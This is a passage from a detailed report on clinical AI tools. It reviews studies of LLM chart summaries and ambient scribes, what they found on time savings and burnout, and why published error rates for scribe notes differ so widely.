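The pilot also shows why a physician may want a summary most when least able to check it. April Liang, a hospitalist and one of the researchers, found the drafts most helpful for complicated patients with long stays whom she met shortly before discharge. One draft included an anemia that was important for the patient's family doctor to know about, and Liang said the drafts had highlighted things she wasn't fully aware of. This helps, but a physician who meets a patient that late is also less likely to notice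 if the draft leaves something out.

Average burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a four-point scale, though the pilot had no control group. Stanford kept the tool in use for another six months, then turned it off in April 2026 before introducing a similar one from its record vendor.

### Limits on what a chart summary covers

For summaries that clinicians read before or during care, the evidence comes mostly from users' comments. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl and colleagues (2026) collected feedback on 208 summaries of real patients' notes. Physicians rated 133 positive and 75 negative, and wrote comments on 147. Two physicians trained in informatics then sorted the comments by subject.

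Ten physicians wrote comments. Kahl and colleagues counted 71 positive comments, 46 about omissions, 27 about token limits, 20 about confusing content, 5 about hallucinations and 1 about bias. Nobody checked every summary for missing facts, so the actual omission rate could be much higher than 46 in 147.

The comments about token limits concern notes that the tool could not take in at all. As of early 2026, Epic's outpatient tool could summarize up to 30 notes or 24,000 characters (about 4,000 words), according to Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial registrations. The median emergency patient in the Wisconsin study had nearly 59,000 words of notes, so under that limit a summary could cover about 7% of them. Epic's tool picks recent notes automatically, or the clinician can choose them by hand.

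As with ChatEHR's time window, a reviewer who compared such a summary only with the notes it covered might find nothing missing.

### Why omissions outnumber hallucinations

A summary has to leave out most of its source. In the UCSF emergency study, GPT-4 cut each note by about 70%, and any of those cuts could have removed something important. Developers work hard to prevent hallucinations, in which the model adds something the source doesn't contain. UCSF instructed GPT-4 to include only information from the note. In its prompt for the Dutch test, Epic also discouraged unsupported conclusions, but it instructed the model to leave out routine or non-critical details.

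That last instruction is reasonable, but it depends on the model correctly identifying which details are routine. A normal blood test is routine for most patients but important if the doctor suspected a heart attack. For example, one of the UCSF omissions was a set of normal results for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle.

Like Stanford's automated check of ChatEHR, the final step of MedAgentBrief checks only for unsupported statements. The second step lets the model add facts from each note, which may be why the share of key facts rose.

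Part of the gap between omissions and hallucinations may reflect how reviewers count them. Reviewers can usually agree that a colonoscopy never happened, but whether a summary should have mentioned a normal abdomen depends on what the reader wants. A reviewer who prefers long summaries will find more omissions in the same text. In the study by Williams and colleagues, reviewers' initial agreement was lowest for omissions, at 91.9%, compared with 93.6% for hallucinations and 95.8% for inaccuracies.

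### What reviewers could and could not notice

*Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) tested one-sentence summaries that GPT-4o wrote for 99 emergency visits at UCSF. Emergency physicians open their notes with such a sentence, which gives the patient's relevant history and current problem. GPT-4o received the problem and could choose from up to seven documents from the patient's last hospital admission, such as the discharge summary and a scan report. Twenty-one emergency physicians compared its sentences with the ones the original doctors wrote.

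They rated the LLM higher than the physician for accuracy (4.18 against 3.40 on a five-point scale), completeness (3.69 against 3.25) and usefulness. Their overall preferences were closer, with 50 for the LLM, 38 for the physician and 11 ties, a difference that could be due to chance.

The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage. They had written their sentences after talking to the patient, but the reviewers saw only the old documents that the LLM could also use. If a physician mentioned a new drug that the patient had reported, the reviewers might have marked it as an error. Golchini and colleagues therefore say their results are probably an upper limit on the LLM's advantage. The reviewers also could not notice when both sentences missed something from an earlier admission.

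The studies differ just as much in what their reviewers had to work with:

| Study | What reviewers had besides the summary | Who decided which facts mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | The one note it was based on | Two residents |
| UCSF hospital courses | All notes before discharge | Two hospitalists |
| Grolleau and colleagues | Three chosen facts per patient | Senior physicians, using the original discharge summary |
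| Golchini and colleagues | Selected notes from the last admission | One emergency physician per case |
| Mehri and colleagues | The physician's version, but no chart | Two clinicians |
| MedAgentBrief pilot | Their own knowledge of the patient | The physician who received the draft |
| Kahl and colleagues | Whatever they knew or looked up | The physician using the tool |

Without the chart, the Dutch reviewers could see that a summary lacked a plan or that the LLM had omitted something the physician included, but they could not detect a fact missing from both versions. They reported no hallucinations, but a plausible one would have been almost impossible for them to spot. Mehri and colleagues point out that family doctors often read discharge summaries without the chart too, so the trust ratings are realistic even though the error counts are unreliable.

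In Stanford's test with key facts, physicians picked the facts from a discharge summary that a colleague had written, so anything the colleague left out could not count against the LLM. The test also cannot fairly compare the LLM's summary with the colleague's, which contains all the key facts by design. An LLM could also suggest facts for the physicians to accept, edit or reject, which may have made the test easier if LLMs tend to overlook the same kinds of fact.

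Physicians in the Stanford test did not always agree on whether a summary contained a given fact, even with the fact written down in front of them. Seven physicians judged each fact, and each physician's agreement with the majority of the other six averaged 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For instance, if a summary mentioned a drug but not the reason for it, one physician could count the fact as included while another did not.

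Physicians' comments are the weakest way to count omissions, and they may undercount visible errors too. Physicians noted inaccuracies in 20 of 100 MedAgentBrief drafts, whereas Stanford's automated check estimated an average of 1.60 inaccuracies per ChatEHR summary. This gap is large enough to make a low number of complaints poor evidence of accuracy, but it doesn't measure what the physicians overlooked, because the two tools do different jobs and the automated check also makes mistakes.

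The UCSF comparison of hospital courses has the best design of these studies. Its reviewers read all the notes, did not know who had written each summary, and checked the physicians' summaries by the same standard as the LLM's. The LLM omitted about twice as much as the physicians did. It was a 2024 model, and none of the other studies described here repeated the test with a current one.

### Effects on decisions and patients

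None of these studies measured whether a summary changed a clinician's decision or a patient's health. Their harm scores are physicians' predictions of how an error might affect a patient.

Two other studies came somewhat closer to clinical work. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians used LLM summaries to answer questionnaires about patients' charts and rated 93.1% of the summaries very or somewhat useful, though these ratings are still opinions. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a randomized trial at Kyoto University Hospital, in which 17 eye doctors wrote discharge summaries and referrals for invented patients, either from scratch or by editing an LLM's drafts. The researchers measured writing time and document quality. Doctors with drafts finished the discharge summaries about a minute sooner,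 but the difference could be due to chance.

In a larger trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, described in *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, researchers randomly assigned 284 outpatient clinicians to use Epic's chart summary tool in their clinics or work as usual for 90 days. The registered completion date was May 1, 2026, but the registry entries list no results.

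The trial's main outcome is how demanding clinicians find visit preparation, scored from 0 to 400 using their own ratings of mental, physical and time demands and effort. The researchers also planned to measure time spent in the chart, professional fulfillment, satisfaction and patients' experience of care. The published description does not mention counting missed facts or wrong prescriptions. A doctor whose summary left out Mrs. Pask's throat swelling might well report that preparing for her visit was easy.

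## Ambient scribes in use: what trials and large deployments found

Researchers have tested ambient scribes more thoroughly than chart summaries, with at least three randomized trials and several studies covering thousands of clinicians. Scribes save most clinicians a modest amount of time, and many find their work less exhausting with them, which helps explain why hospitals adopted them so quickly. None of these studies shows whether scribes make patients safer or less safe.

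### The UCLA trial

Before its trial of chart summaries, UCLA tested two scribes. According to *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an early version of the results, the team recruited 313 outpatient physicians through department emails and referrals from leaders. Of these, 238 physicians in 14 specialties qualified. From November 4, 2024, to January 3, 2025, a third of them had Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third had a scribe called Nabla, and a third wrote notes as usual. The final paper, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), reports these differences from usual care:

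| Outcome | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time writing each note | 1.7% less (could be chance) | 9.5% less |
| Burnout and work environment, 10 to 50, higher is better | 2.83 higher | 2.69 higher |
| Task load, 0 to 400 | 39.9 lower | 31.7 lower (could be chance) |
| Work exhaustion, 0 to 4 | 0.32 lower | 0.23 lower (could be chance) |

UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that physicians using the AI scribe Nabla cut their time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a saving of 41 seconds. The control group, physicians without a scribe, also became 18 seconds faster, so Nabla accounts for only about 23 seconds of the saving.

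Those averages include many notes that physicians wrote without a scribe. They used DAX in 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%. If all of Nabla's time saving came from the visits where physicians used it, the saving would be about 78 seconds for each of those visits.

DAX users saved hardly any time but reported at least as much relief as Nabla users. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing a note, even if it takes as long. But the physicians knew which group they were in and rated their own exhaustion, so some of those who got a scribe may have felt better partly because they had wanted one.

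Physicians also rated how often the drafts contained clinically significant inaccuracies. On a five-point scale, the averages were 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, which corresponds to "occasionally." Omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common problems. The trial recorded one mild adverse event. Fewer than 10% of patients declined the use of the scribe.

### The Wisconsin and Duke trials

The same journal issue included a trial of the Abridge scribe at the University of Wisconsin. Researchers randomly assigned 66 clinicians to three groups that received the scribe six weeks apart. Throughout the rollout, they could compare clinicians who had the scribe with colleagues still waiting for it.

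*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports heavier use than at UCLA, with a median of 71% of notes. Burnout scores, which averaged 2.49 on a scale from 1 to 5 before the trial, fell by 0.44. Professional fulfillment rose by 0.14, which did not meet the trial's threshold for statistical significance.

Clinicians spent about 22 minutes less per day on notes. They also appeared to do half an hour less work outside working hours, but without the top 3% of daily observations, the reduction shrank to about 11 minutes and could have been due to chance.

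Nearly all of the ten clinicians interviewed after the trial said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the health system took the scribe away. The health system has since expanded it to 556 clinicians. The number of clinicians using remote human scribes has dropped from 250 to 35, saving $4.4 million. Abandoning the AI scribe would now mean rehiring human scribes or asking doctors to type their notes again.

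*Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Duke in which 160 volunteers used two scribes, one after the other, in random order. Personal and work-related burnout fell with both products, but after-hours work hardly changed. Because every participant had a scribe, the trial is better evidence of how the two products compare than of whether using a scribe helps.

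### Five health systems

The largest controlled study covered 8,581 outpatient clinicians at Mass General Brigham, Emory, Yale New Haven and the University of California health systems in San Francisco and Davis. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who did not. They measured time per eight hours of scheduled patient care, roughly a full clinic day.

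The study wasn't randomized, and at four of the five sites clinicians chose whether to have a scribe. To allow for differences between the groups, the researchers compared the change in each group's times. Daily documentation time fell by about 7 minutes among clinicians with a scribe and rose by about 7 minutes among the others, a gap of roughly 13 minutes. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 16 minutes, or 10% of documentation time. Total time in the record system fell by 13.4 minutes, or 3%.

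After-hours work fell by 3.1 minutes, which could be due to chance, though some of the alternative analyses found a significant drop. This is disappointing because vendors often promote ambient scribes as a way to end evenings spent on paperwork.

Clinicians with a scribe also delivered 0.49 more visits per week than expected, worth about $167 a month in revenue. Average weekly visits fell in both groups during the study, but they fell less among clinicians with a scribe (from 28.2 to 26.8) than among those without (from 26.3 to 24.5).

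Only 577 of the 1,809 clinicians (32%) used the scribe for at least half of their visits. The true share may be higher, because some vendors couldn't supply usage data and figures were missing for 452 clinicians. It was 43% among those with known usage. The frequent users saved 27 minutes of documentation a day and completed one more visit a week than expected.

### Kaiser Permanente and the Veterans Health Administration

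Between October 2023 and December 2024, 7,260 Kaiser Permanente physicians in Northern California used a scribe in 2,576,627 visits. Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *AI-assisted notetaking gains steady support from Kaiser Permanente physicians* puts the time saved at nearly 16,000 hours. That is about 22 seconds per visit, close to Nabla's average at UCLA.

Permanente Medicine's *AI scribes save physicians time, improve patient interactions and work satisfaction* reports that the top third of users accounted for 89% of the scribe's use and saved two and a half times as much time per note as less frequent users. Practice may have made them faster, or the physicians who saved the most time may have chosen to use it more. If the second explanation is right, getting reluctant colleagues to use the scribe more would save less time than these figures suggest.

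The Veterans Health Administration piloted scribes at about ten medical centers in late 2025 and is trying to bring them to all its facilities in 2026 (Becker's Hospital Review, *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed*, 2026). At Jefferson Health, after-hours work fell by up to 16.6% (Bruce, *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*, 2026). Such "up to" figures are hard to compare with the averages from the trials.

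Scribes also save much less time in practice than in a simulation. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that a scribe cut documentation time by 69% in simulated primary care visits.

### Relief without much saved time

The largest improvements in burnout come from studies without a control group. For example, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The scribe's novelty could explain part of such a quick change, although the improvement in the Wisconsin trial lasted until the trial ended.

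Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-system study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the modest time savings were unlikely to account fully for the changes in burnout that other studies had found. The DAX results at UCLA suggest the same.

Clinicians may also overestimate how much time they save. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot at one medical group, the software's logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day in note writing, but most participants reported saving hours each week outside clinic time. The two measures cover somewhat different people and kinds of work, so they needn't match exactly. The pilot found no significant change in burnout.

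*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review that pooled results from many studies, rated the evidence for time savings as low-certainty. It also estimated the range of effects on burnout that a new hospital should expect, and that range included no effect. Most of the research covered just two products, Abridge and DAX Copilot.

### Whether freed attention improves care

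Scribes may help patients more by freeing the doctor to watch them than by saving time. This could improve the consultation even if it takes just as long. When Mrs. Pask looks at the floor before saying she does "not really" take ibuprofen, a doctor facing the screen would miss the hesitation, but one facing her might ask again and learn that she takes it most evenings for her knees. Her answer would then be in the transcript, so the note could be more accurate too.

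The best evidence that scribes free up clinicians' attention comes from Singapore, where observers sat in on 169 consultations by nine clinicians, some with an ambient scribe and some without. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026) reports that eye contact took up 77.1% of the consultation with a scribe, compared with 69.6% without one. Documentation time fell from 5.3 minutes to 4.5, while the length of the consultation did not change significantly. The clinicians were experienced users and knew they were being observed, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

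Many patients notice a difference. Of 39 patients surveyed in Singapore, 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more. At Kaiser Permanente, 47% of the 118 patients who answered a survey thought their doctor had looked at the screen less, but 56% saw no effect on how much the doctor spoke to them directly. In Wisconsin, 20 of 856 invited patients agreed to be interviewed, and they described more attentive clinicians and clearer explanations. Those 20 probably had stronger views than most.

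None of these studies checked whether the extra attention led to better diagnoses or treatment. Typing may also have benefits that a scribe removes. Leung and colleagues suggest that writing a note may help a clinician remember the patient, though the evidence they cite comes from a writing task outside medicine.

### Whether more patients will fill the saved time

A clinic could also use the saved time to see more patients. This would help people waiting for an appointment, but clinicians would have another draft to check for each extra patient. In the study that found the large fall in burnout, clinicians with a scribe were more likely to agree that they could fit in an urgent patient.

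So far, the increase in visits has been small. In Rotenstein and colleagues' study, it was half a visit per week, and none of the five health systems required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe. A hospital that expects scribes to cover their own cost may add that requirement if $167 a month is less than the license fee.

Longer notes may also take up some of the time that scribes save. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarizes a study in which documentation time fell modestly while notes grew longer. The reduced time leaves clinicians little time to read the notes carefully, though it is not a problem if they were only typing less.

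On the other hand, clinicians may use some of the saved time to check the notes. In the five-system study, documentation time fell by more than total time in the record system did, so some of the saved minutes probably went to other work there. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that this work may have included reviewing notes for accuracy, answering patients' messages and following up on test results, but they didn't measure how clinicians divided the time.

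### What the studies can show about safety

Time spent in a note is a poor guide to safety because it includes both writing and checking. A doctor who signs the draft within seconds, without reading it, would lower a trial's average time more than one who reads every line and corrects two, which may take three minutes.

The error ratings at UCLA, like physicians' comments on chart summaries, reflect only the errors that someone noticed. They also cover only the scribes' drafts, so they do not show whether physicians' typed notes were better. Independent checks of scribe notes have found widely varying error rates. The quality checks in these deployments were limited. Kaiser Permanente scored 35 transcripts during its pilot, and Wisconsin used an LLM judge to score 7,966 notes.

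The trials were also too small to detect rare harm. Physicians at UCLA used a scribe in about 15,250 visits, and the trial recorded no serious harm. When an event does not occur in *n* independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Here that is about one visit in 5,000. At that rate, Kaiser Permanente's 2.6 million visits would have included about 500 cases of serious harm. There is no evidence that they did, but the UCLA trial can't rule it out.

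A trial would have to be far larger to detect such harm. Suppose errors in typed notes seriously harm one patient in every 5,000 visits, and scribes double that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 118,000 visits in each group, even if physicians used the scribe in every visit and the researchers found every case of harm. The UCLA trial had about 24,000 visits in each scribe group.

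Kaiser Permanente has enough visits to study harm to patients, but the published results cover time and satisfaction instead. In August 2025, Leung and colleagues pointed out that nobody was systematically collecting data on clinical errors or patient harm caused by ambient scribes.

Harm may also appear in another clinic, long after a trial ends. UCLA's trial, for example, lasted two months. If a scribe leaves out Mrs. Pask's evening ibuprofen, her ulcer might bleed again months later, and an emergency physician would have no reason to connect the bleed to that note.

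Afshar and Baumann warn that vendors can update a scribe without notice, so the version clinicians use in week 15 may differ from the one they used in week 2. Wisconsin's health system therefore tests for sudden shifts in its documentation and usage figures over rolling two-week periods. These tests could reveal an update that makes notes much longer, but probably not one that makes the scribe omit a few more medications from notes.

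## Errors in scribe notes, and why published rates disagree

Researchers who compare AI scribes' notes with the conversations they summarize have reported error rates from 1.5% to 97%. Differences in product quality explain only part of that range. The researchers also counted different things and disagreed about how serious a discrepancy must be to count as an error.

The audits cover drafts that clinicians had not yet corrected. Taylor Anderson, who led one of them, told Federal Practitioner in 2026 that no research had examined the edited notes that go into the chart.

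### Audits by clinicians

Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. Medical residents read the doctor's lines and a researcher read the patient's, while one of two commercial scribes listened. The residents then found 127 errors in the 44 draft notes, or 2.9 per note, though 13 notes had none. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. One note, for example, described an ear examination but left out which ear. The second product more often included irrelevant or misplaced text, which made up 25% of its errors and 6% of the first product's.

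Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, instead checked each note against a list of key elements that two clinical experts had prepared beforehand. They tested five scribes, four commercial and one free, on recordings of 14 simulated visits, played in a quiet room. On average, the scribes omitted or garbled 26.3% of the listed elements, or 16.4 per visit, and 76.3% of the errors were omissions. About three errors per visit could have caused moderate or severe harm.

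The free scribe got 46.1% of the elements wrong, compared with 16.7% to 23.3% for the commercial ones. It also made the only error that the graders thought could be fatal. A doctor had ordered immediate admission and an antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia and sepsis, but the note said that the doctor would consider admission and start antibiotics only after confirming an infection.

The scribes often failed on different elements. All five got the same element right only 35.8% of the time and wrong only 4.3% of the time, so a clinician who has learned one product's weaknesses can't assume another has the same ones.

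Most of the errors seem to have arisen after transcription. The four scribes that produced transcripts made about 14 substantive transcription errors per visit, but only a fifth of these (fewer than three) affected the note.

Anderson and colleagues counted more than five times as many errors per visit as Biro did. The visits and products differed, but so did the methods for finding errors. A grader with a checklist of roughly 60 elements marks each missing one, while a resident reading a fluent draft has to remember what it leaves out. For this reason, Biro suspects that omissions are the hardest errors for clinicians to notice.

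Physicians in real clinics reported even fewer errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports on 31 volunteer physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used a scribe for two months in 2024 and rated 356 of its 7,545 drafts. They found omissions in 18% of the rated drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the scribe had misreported something from the visit or attributed it to the wrong person. This last group may overlap with the other two. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that the physician considered a serious risk if left uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

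In the survey, physicians reported whether the draft left out anything they would have included, so each doctor's own habits were the standard. They usually rated a draft from memory, about four hours after the visit, so the 18% includes only omissions they noticed. Most rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested.

The lowest rates come from a vendor. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences in notes that LLMs wrote under 18 experimental set-ups. Hallucinations appeared in 1.47% of the notes' sentences, and the notes omitted something important from 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences. In the preprint, Asgari and colleagues all list an affiliation with Tortus AI, a London company that sells a scribe. The company benefits from low error rates, though that doesn't make these rates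 wrong.

### The Veterans Health Administration comparison

The Veterans Health Administration scored the quality of notes instead of counting errors. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes how 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters scored each note on 10 qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organization, without knowing who or what had written it.

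The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. According to epocrates, the largest gap was in a back pain case with background noise, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes 20.3. The clinicians were not working in a real clinic with another patient waiting, so their notes may have been better than usual.

A quality score is also a poor substitute for an error count. Anderson and colleagues used a similar scale, and the scribe with the fewest errors ranked fourth of five on it. A note can be well organized and easy to read and still omit the patient's allergy. The Veterans study is good evidence that raters preferred the clinicians' notes, but it doesn't show how many errors either set contained.

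### How Fox and colleagues counted errors

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial scribes and then measured how much their own method had affected the result. The authors work for Composo, which sells software for evaluating AI applications (Maginative, *Composo Secures $2M to Help Enterprises Evaluate AI Applications*) and benefits if hospitals distrust vendors' error rates. They used none of Composo's commercial products in the audit, and they published their instructions and all their findings. They did not name the scribes or release the notes, so outsiders can repeat the method but cannot recheck the results for each product.

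The audit used 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were British primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated American visits, and the authors wrote the other 40. Because one scribe produced two versions of each note, there were 565 notes in all, most of them from August 2026. The software then looked for errors in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, checked each note against its transcript 12 times. Eleven checks each looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and the last looked for anything else. Together they proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
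2. The same model discarded the candidates it had rated unimportant, leaving 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each tried to refute every remaining candidate. If they disagreed, a third model decided. Only 618 candidates, about one in ten, survived.

These 618 findings came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. Several checks could find the same error, so the authors estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors. These duplicates do not affect the 31.3%, which counts each note once.

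The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medications. One note recorded half the actual dose of paracetamol. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another 53 findings, all from one product, were working diagnoses that the clinician had shared with the patient but were missing from the note. Smaller groups included records of examinations that never took place and a retracted treatment recorded as given.

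In 93 findings, the scribe invented an identity. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe called the patient "Gemzar," a brand of chemotherapy. None of the scribes had access to the patient's record, whereas many hospitals connect their scribes to it. In 44 other findings, the scribe replaced a word like "yesterday" with a calendar date, which may be legitimate if the scribe knows the date of the visit. Without these two groups, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

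Removing them also changes which product looks worst. Scribe C's rate falls from 42.3% to 30.3%, while Scribe B's falls from 40.4% to 31.9%. Neither difference between the two is statistically meaningful, but a hospital that chose B over C on the original figures would have based its choice partly on errors caused by the lack of a patient record.

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings. One, an author of the study, agreed with 20 of 21, and the other, who had no part in the study, agreed with all 12. The authors had also mixed in 13 important-looking candidates that the models had rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors. Because the clinicians disagreed with only one of the 46 items they saw, the check doesn't show whether the models rejected many real errors or clinicians tend to agree with whatever a reviewer flags.

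### How the instructions changed the result

For their main experiment, Fox and colleagues took about a fifth of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again. They changed only the instructions and kept the model, transcripts, notes and settings the same.

Under the original, strict instructions, the model had to refute a candidate error if it reasonably could, and reject it when uncertain. It also had to exclude anything clinically immaterial, normal documentation conventions and justified inferences. Under the lenient instructions, the model had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, even if the problem was minor or arguable.

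| Reviewer and instructions | Candidates accepted as errors | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same model accepted more than eight times as many candidates with lenient instructions as with strict ones, reversing 902 rejections and no acceptances. Changing the model mattered less, but GPT-5.5 still found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under the same strict instructions.

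If a scribe records Mrs. Pask's penicillin allergy under "social history," a strict reviewer can decide this isn't an error because the fact is in the note. A lenient reviewer would count it as an error, since a doctor about to prescribe amoxicillin will look in the allergy section. The strict reviewers accepted 4.3% of candidate errors involving text under the wrong heading, and the lenient one accepted 88.5%.

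A hospital needs a fairly strict standard to estimate how often a draft could hurt someone and a lenient one to estimate how much editing its doctors face, so neither 27.8% nor 96.5% is the true rate. The strict standard in this experiment may be too strict even for safety, because clinicians endorsed all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw.

The experiment covers only the review stage. The table leaves out any mistake that none of the 12 checks proposed, and nobody examined the 7,780 candidates that the model discarded as unimportant before the review. The lenient result also comes from a single model.

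Vendors have also found that their products' error rates depend on what counts as an error and how the notes are reviewed. Fox and colleagues cite one company whose rate of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when it stopped counting clinically reasonable inferences as errors. Another reported errors in 24.4% of its notes when an automated reviewer checked them and 6.2% when clinicians checked them unaided.

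### Rates per note, per error and per sentence

Consider five invented notes of 20 sentences each, written from conversations of 100 sentences each:

- Mrs. Pask's note omits the throat swelling and the ibuprofen that she told the doctor about, and it gives her pantoprazole once a day instead of twice.
- The second note omits advice to stay off work for two days.
- The third includes a sentence of dietary advice that nobody gave.
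- The fourth lists an inhaler under "social history."
- The fifth gives a cough as lasting three days, when the patient said "two or three."

A strict reviewer counts only the three errors in Mrs. Pask's note, because the others probably wouldn't change anyone's care. A lenient reviewer counts all seven. If each omitted fact took up one sentence of the conversation, the rates are as follows:

| What the rate measures | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
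|---|---|---|
| Notes with at least one error | 1 of 5 (20%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Errors per note | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Omissions as a share of errors | 2 of 3 (67%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Note sentences with a hallucination or inaccuracy | 1 of 100 (1%) | 3 of 100 (3%) |
| Conversation sentences with an omitted fact | 2 of 500 (0.4%) | 3 of 500 (0.6%) |

A vendor could advertise that 99% of the sentences in these five notes are accurate, while a critic could report that every one of the same notes contains an error. Mrs. Pask's three dangerous errors also count the same in the per-note rate as the error about the fifth patient's cough.

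The published hallucination rates of 1.47% of sentences and, in Taylor's study, 11.5% of drafts may not disagree much, because each draft contains many sentences. If hallucinations occurred independently, a 20-sentence note at the per-sentence rate would have a 26% chance of containing at least one. Real hallucinations probably cluster in bad notes, which would lower that figure. Similarly, an omission rate of 3.45% per sentence of conversation amounts to three or four omissions in a 100-sentence conversation.

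The share of errors that are omissions is the least reliable of these measures, because it also depends on how many other errors the reviewers count. In the invented example, the lenient reviewer finds more omissions than the strict one, but they make up a smaller share of the lenient reviewer's total.

In Fox and colleagues' audit, that share was only 23.1%, far below the 54% to 83% that Biro found. The audit's strict reviewer models accepted 24.6% of candidate errors about fabricated content but only 6.1% of those about omissions. Omissions are more a matter of judgment, as they are in chart summaries. The models also rejected an omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note, which explained 10 of 40 sampled rejections. A doctor who reads only the medication list could still miss that fact.

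When Fox and colleagues counted notes instead, 15.4% had at least one accepted omission, close to Taylor's 18%. The match is encouraging but could be a coincidence, because one study relied on strict software and the other on physicians' memories.

The products themselves differ in what they omit. Biro's reviewers applied the same standard to both scribes and still found a 29-point gap in the share of omissions. The type of input a scribe uses also matters. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories. It got 46 of 2,160 data points (2%) wrong, and only 10 of those errors were omissions.

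### Errors in clinicians' own notes

The British and American consultations in Fox and colleagues' audit came with notes written by clinicians. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared these notes with the transcripts. All 53 usable British notes and all 45 usable American ones differed materially from what the patient and clinician had said. The British notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies each, and the American ones 7.1.

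The audit found 1,030 discrepancies in the British notes, including minor ones, and graded 345 of them as critical. Missing facts made up 56% of the total. Other discrepancies were plain errors or left out the clinician's uncertainty. For example, one clinician told a patient "i think you've got a little contusion," but the note gave a definite diagnosis.

The 100% error rate for clinicians' notes and the 31.3% rate for AI scribes' notes come from different standards. The companion paper measured whether facts in the transcript appeared in the note, but clinicians deliberately leave many of those facts out of a good short note. The 100% is more comparable to the 96.5% from the lenient review. Fox and colleagues did not apply the strict review that produced the 31.3% to clinicians' notes, so their audit can't show whether scribes do better or worse than clinicians.

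The companion audit undermines a common way of testing scribes, which is to score their notes against a clinician's. If Mrs. Pask mentions ibuprofen and her doctor leaves it out of the note, a scribe that includes it appears to have invented it, while a scribe that also leaves it out loses no points.

Estimates of errors in human notes vary as widely as those for AI. Anderson and colleagues cite a review that found errors in between 4.8% and 71% of signed notes produced with dictation software. Asgari and colleagues report that better prompts and workflows brought their system's major errors below previously published rates for human note-takers. Because the human rates vary so much, a company can find a published one that its scribe beats without knowing whether the scribe is more accurate than the doctors who would use it.

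A fair comparison of AI and clinicians' notes needs the same visits, the same standard and reviewers who don't know who wrote which note. The Veterans study's quality scores met these conditions, and the clinicians' notes scored better. In a vendor's study cited by Fox and colleagues, reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The physicians' rate is high enough that the reviewers may have been counting things the physicians knew from the chart, so the 11-point difference is more informative than either rate alone.

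The evidence suggests that unedited AI drafts are somewhat worse than notes clinicians write themselves. The evidence is weaker for everyday practice, where clinicians edit the drafts and would otherwise type their notes in a hurry.

### Questions to ask about an error rate

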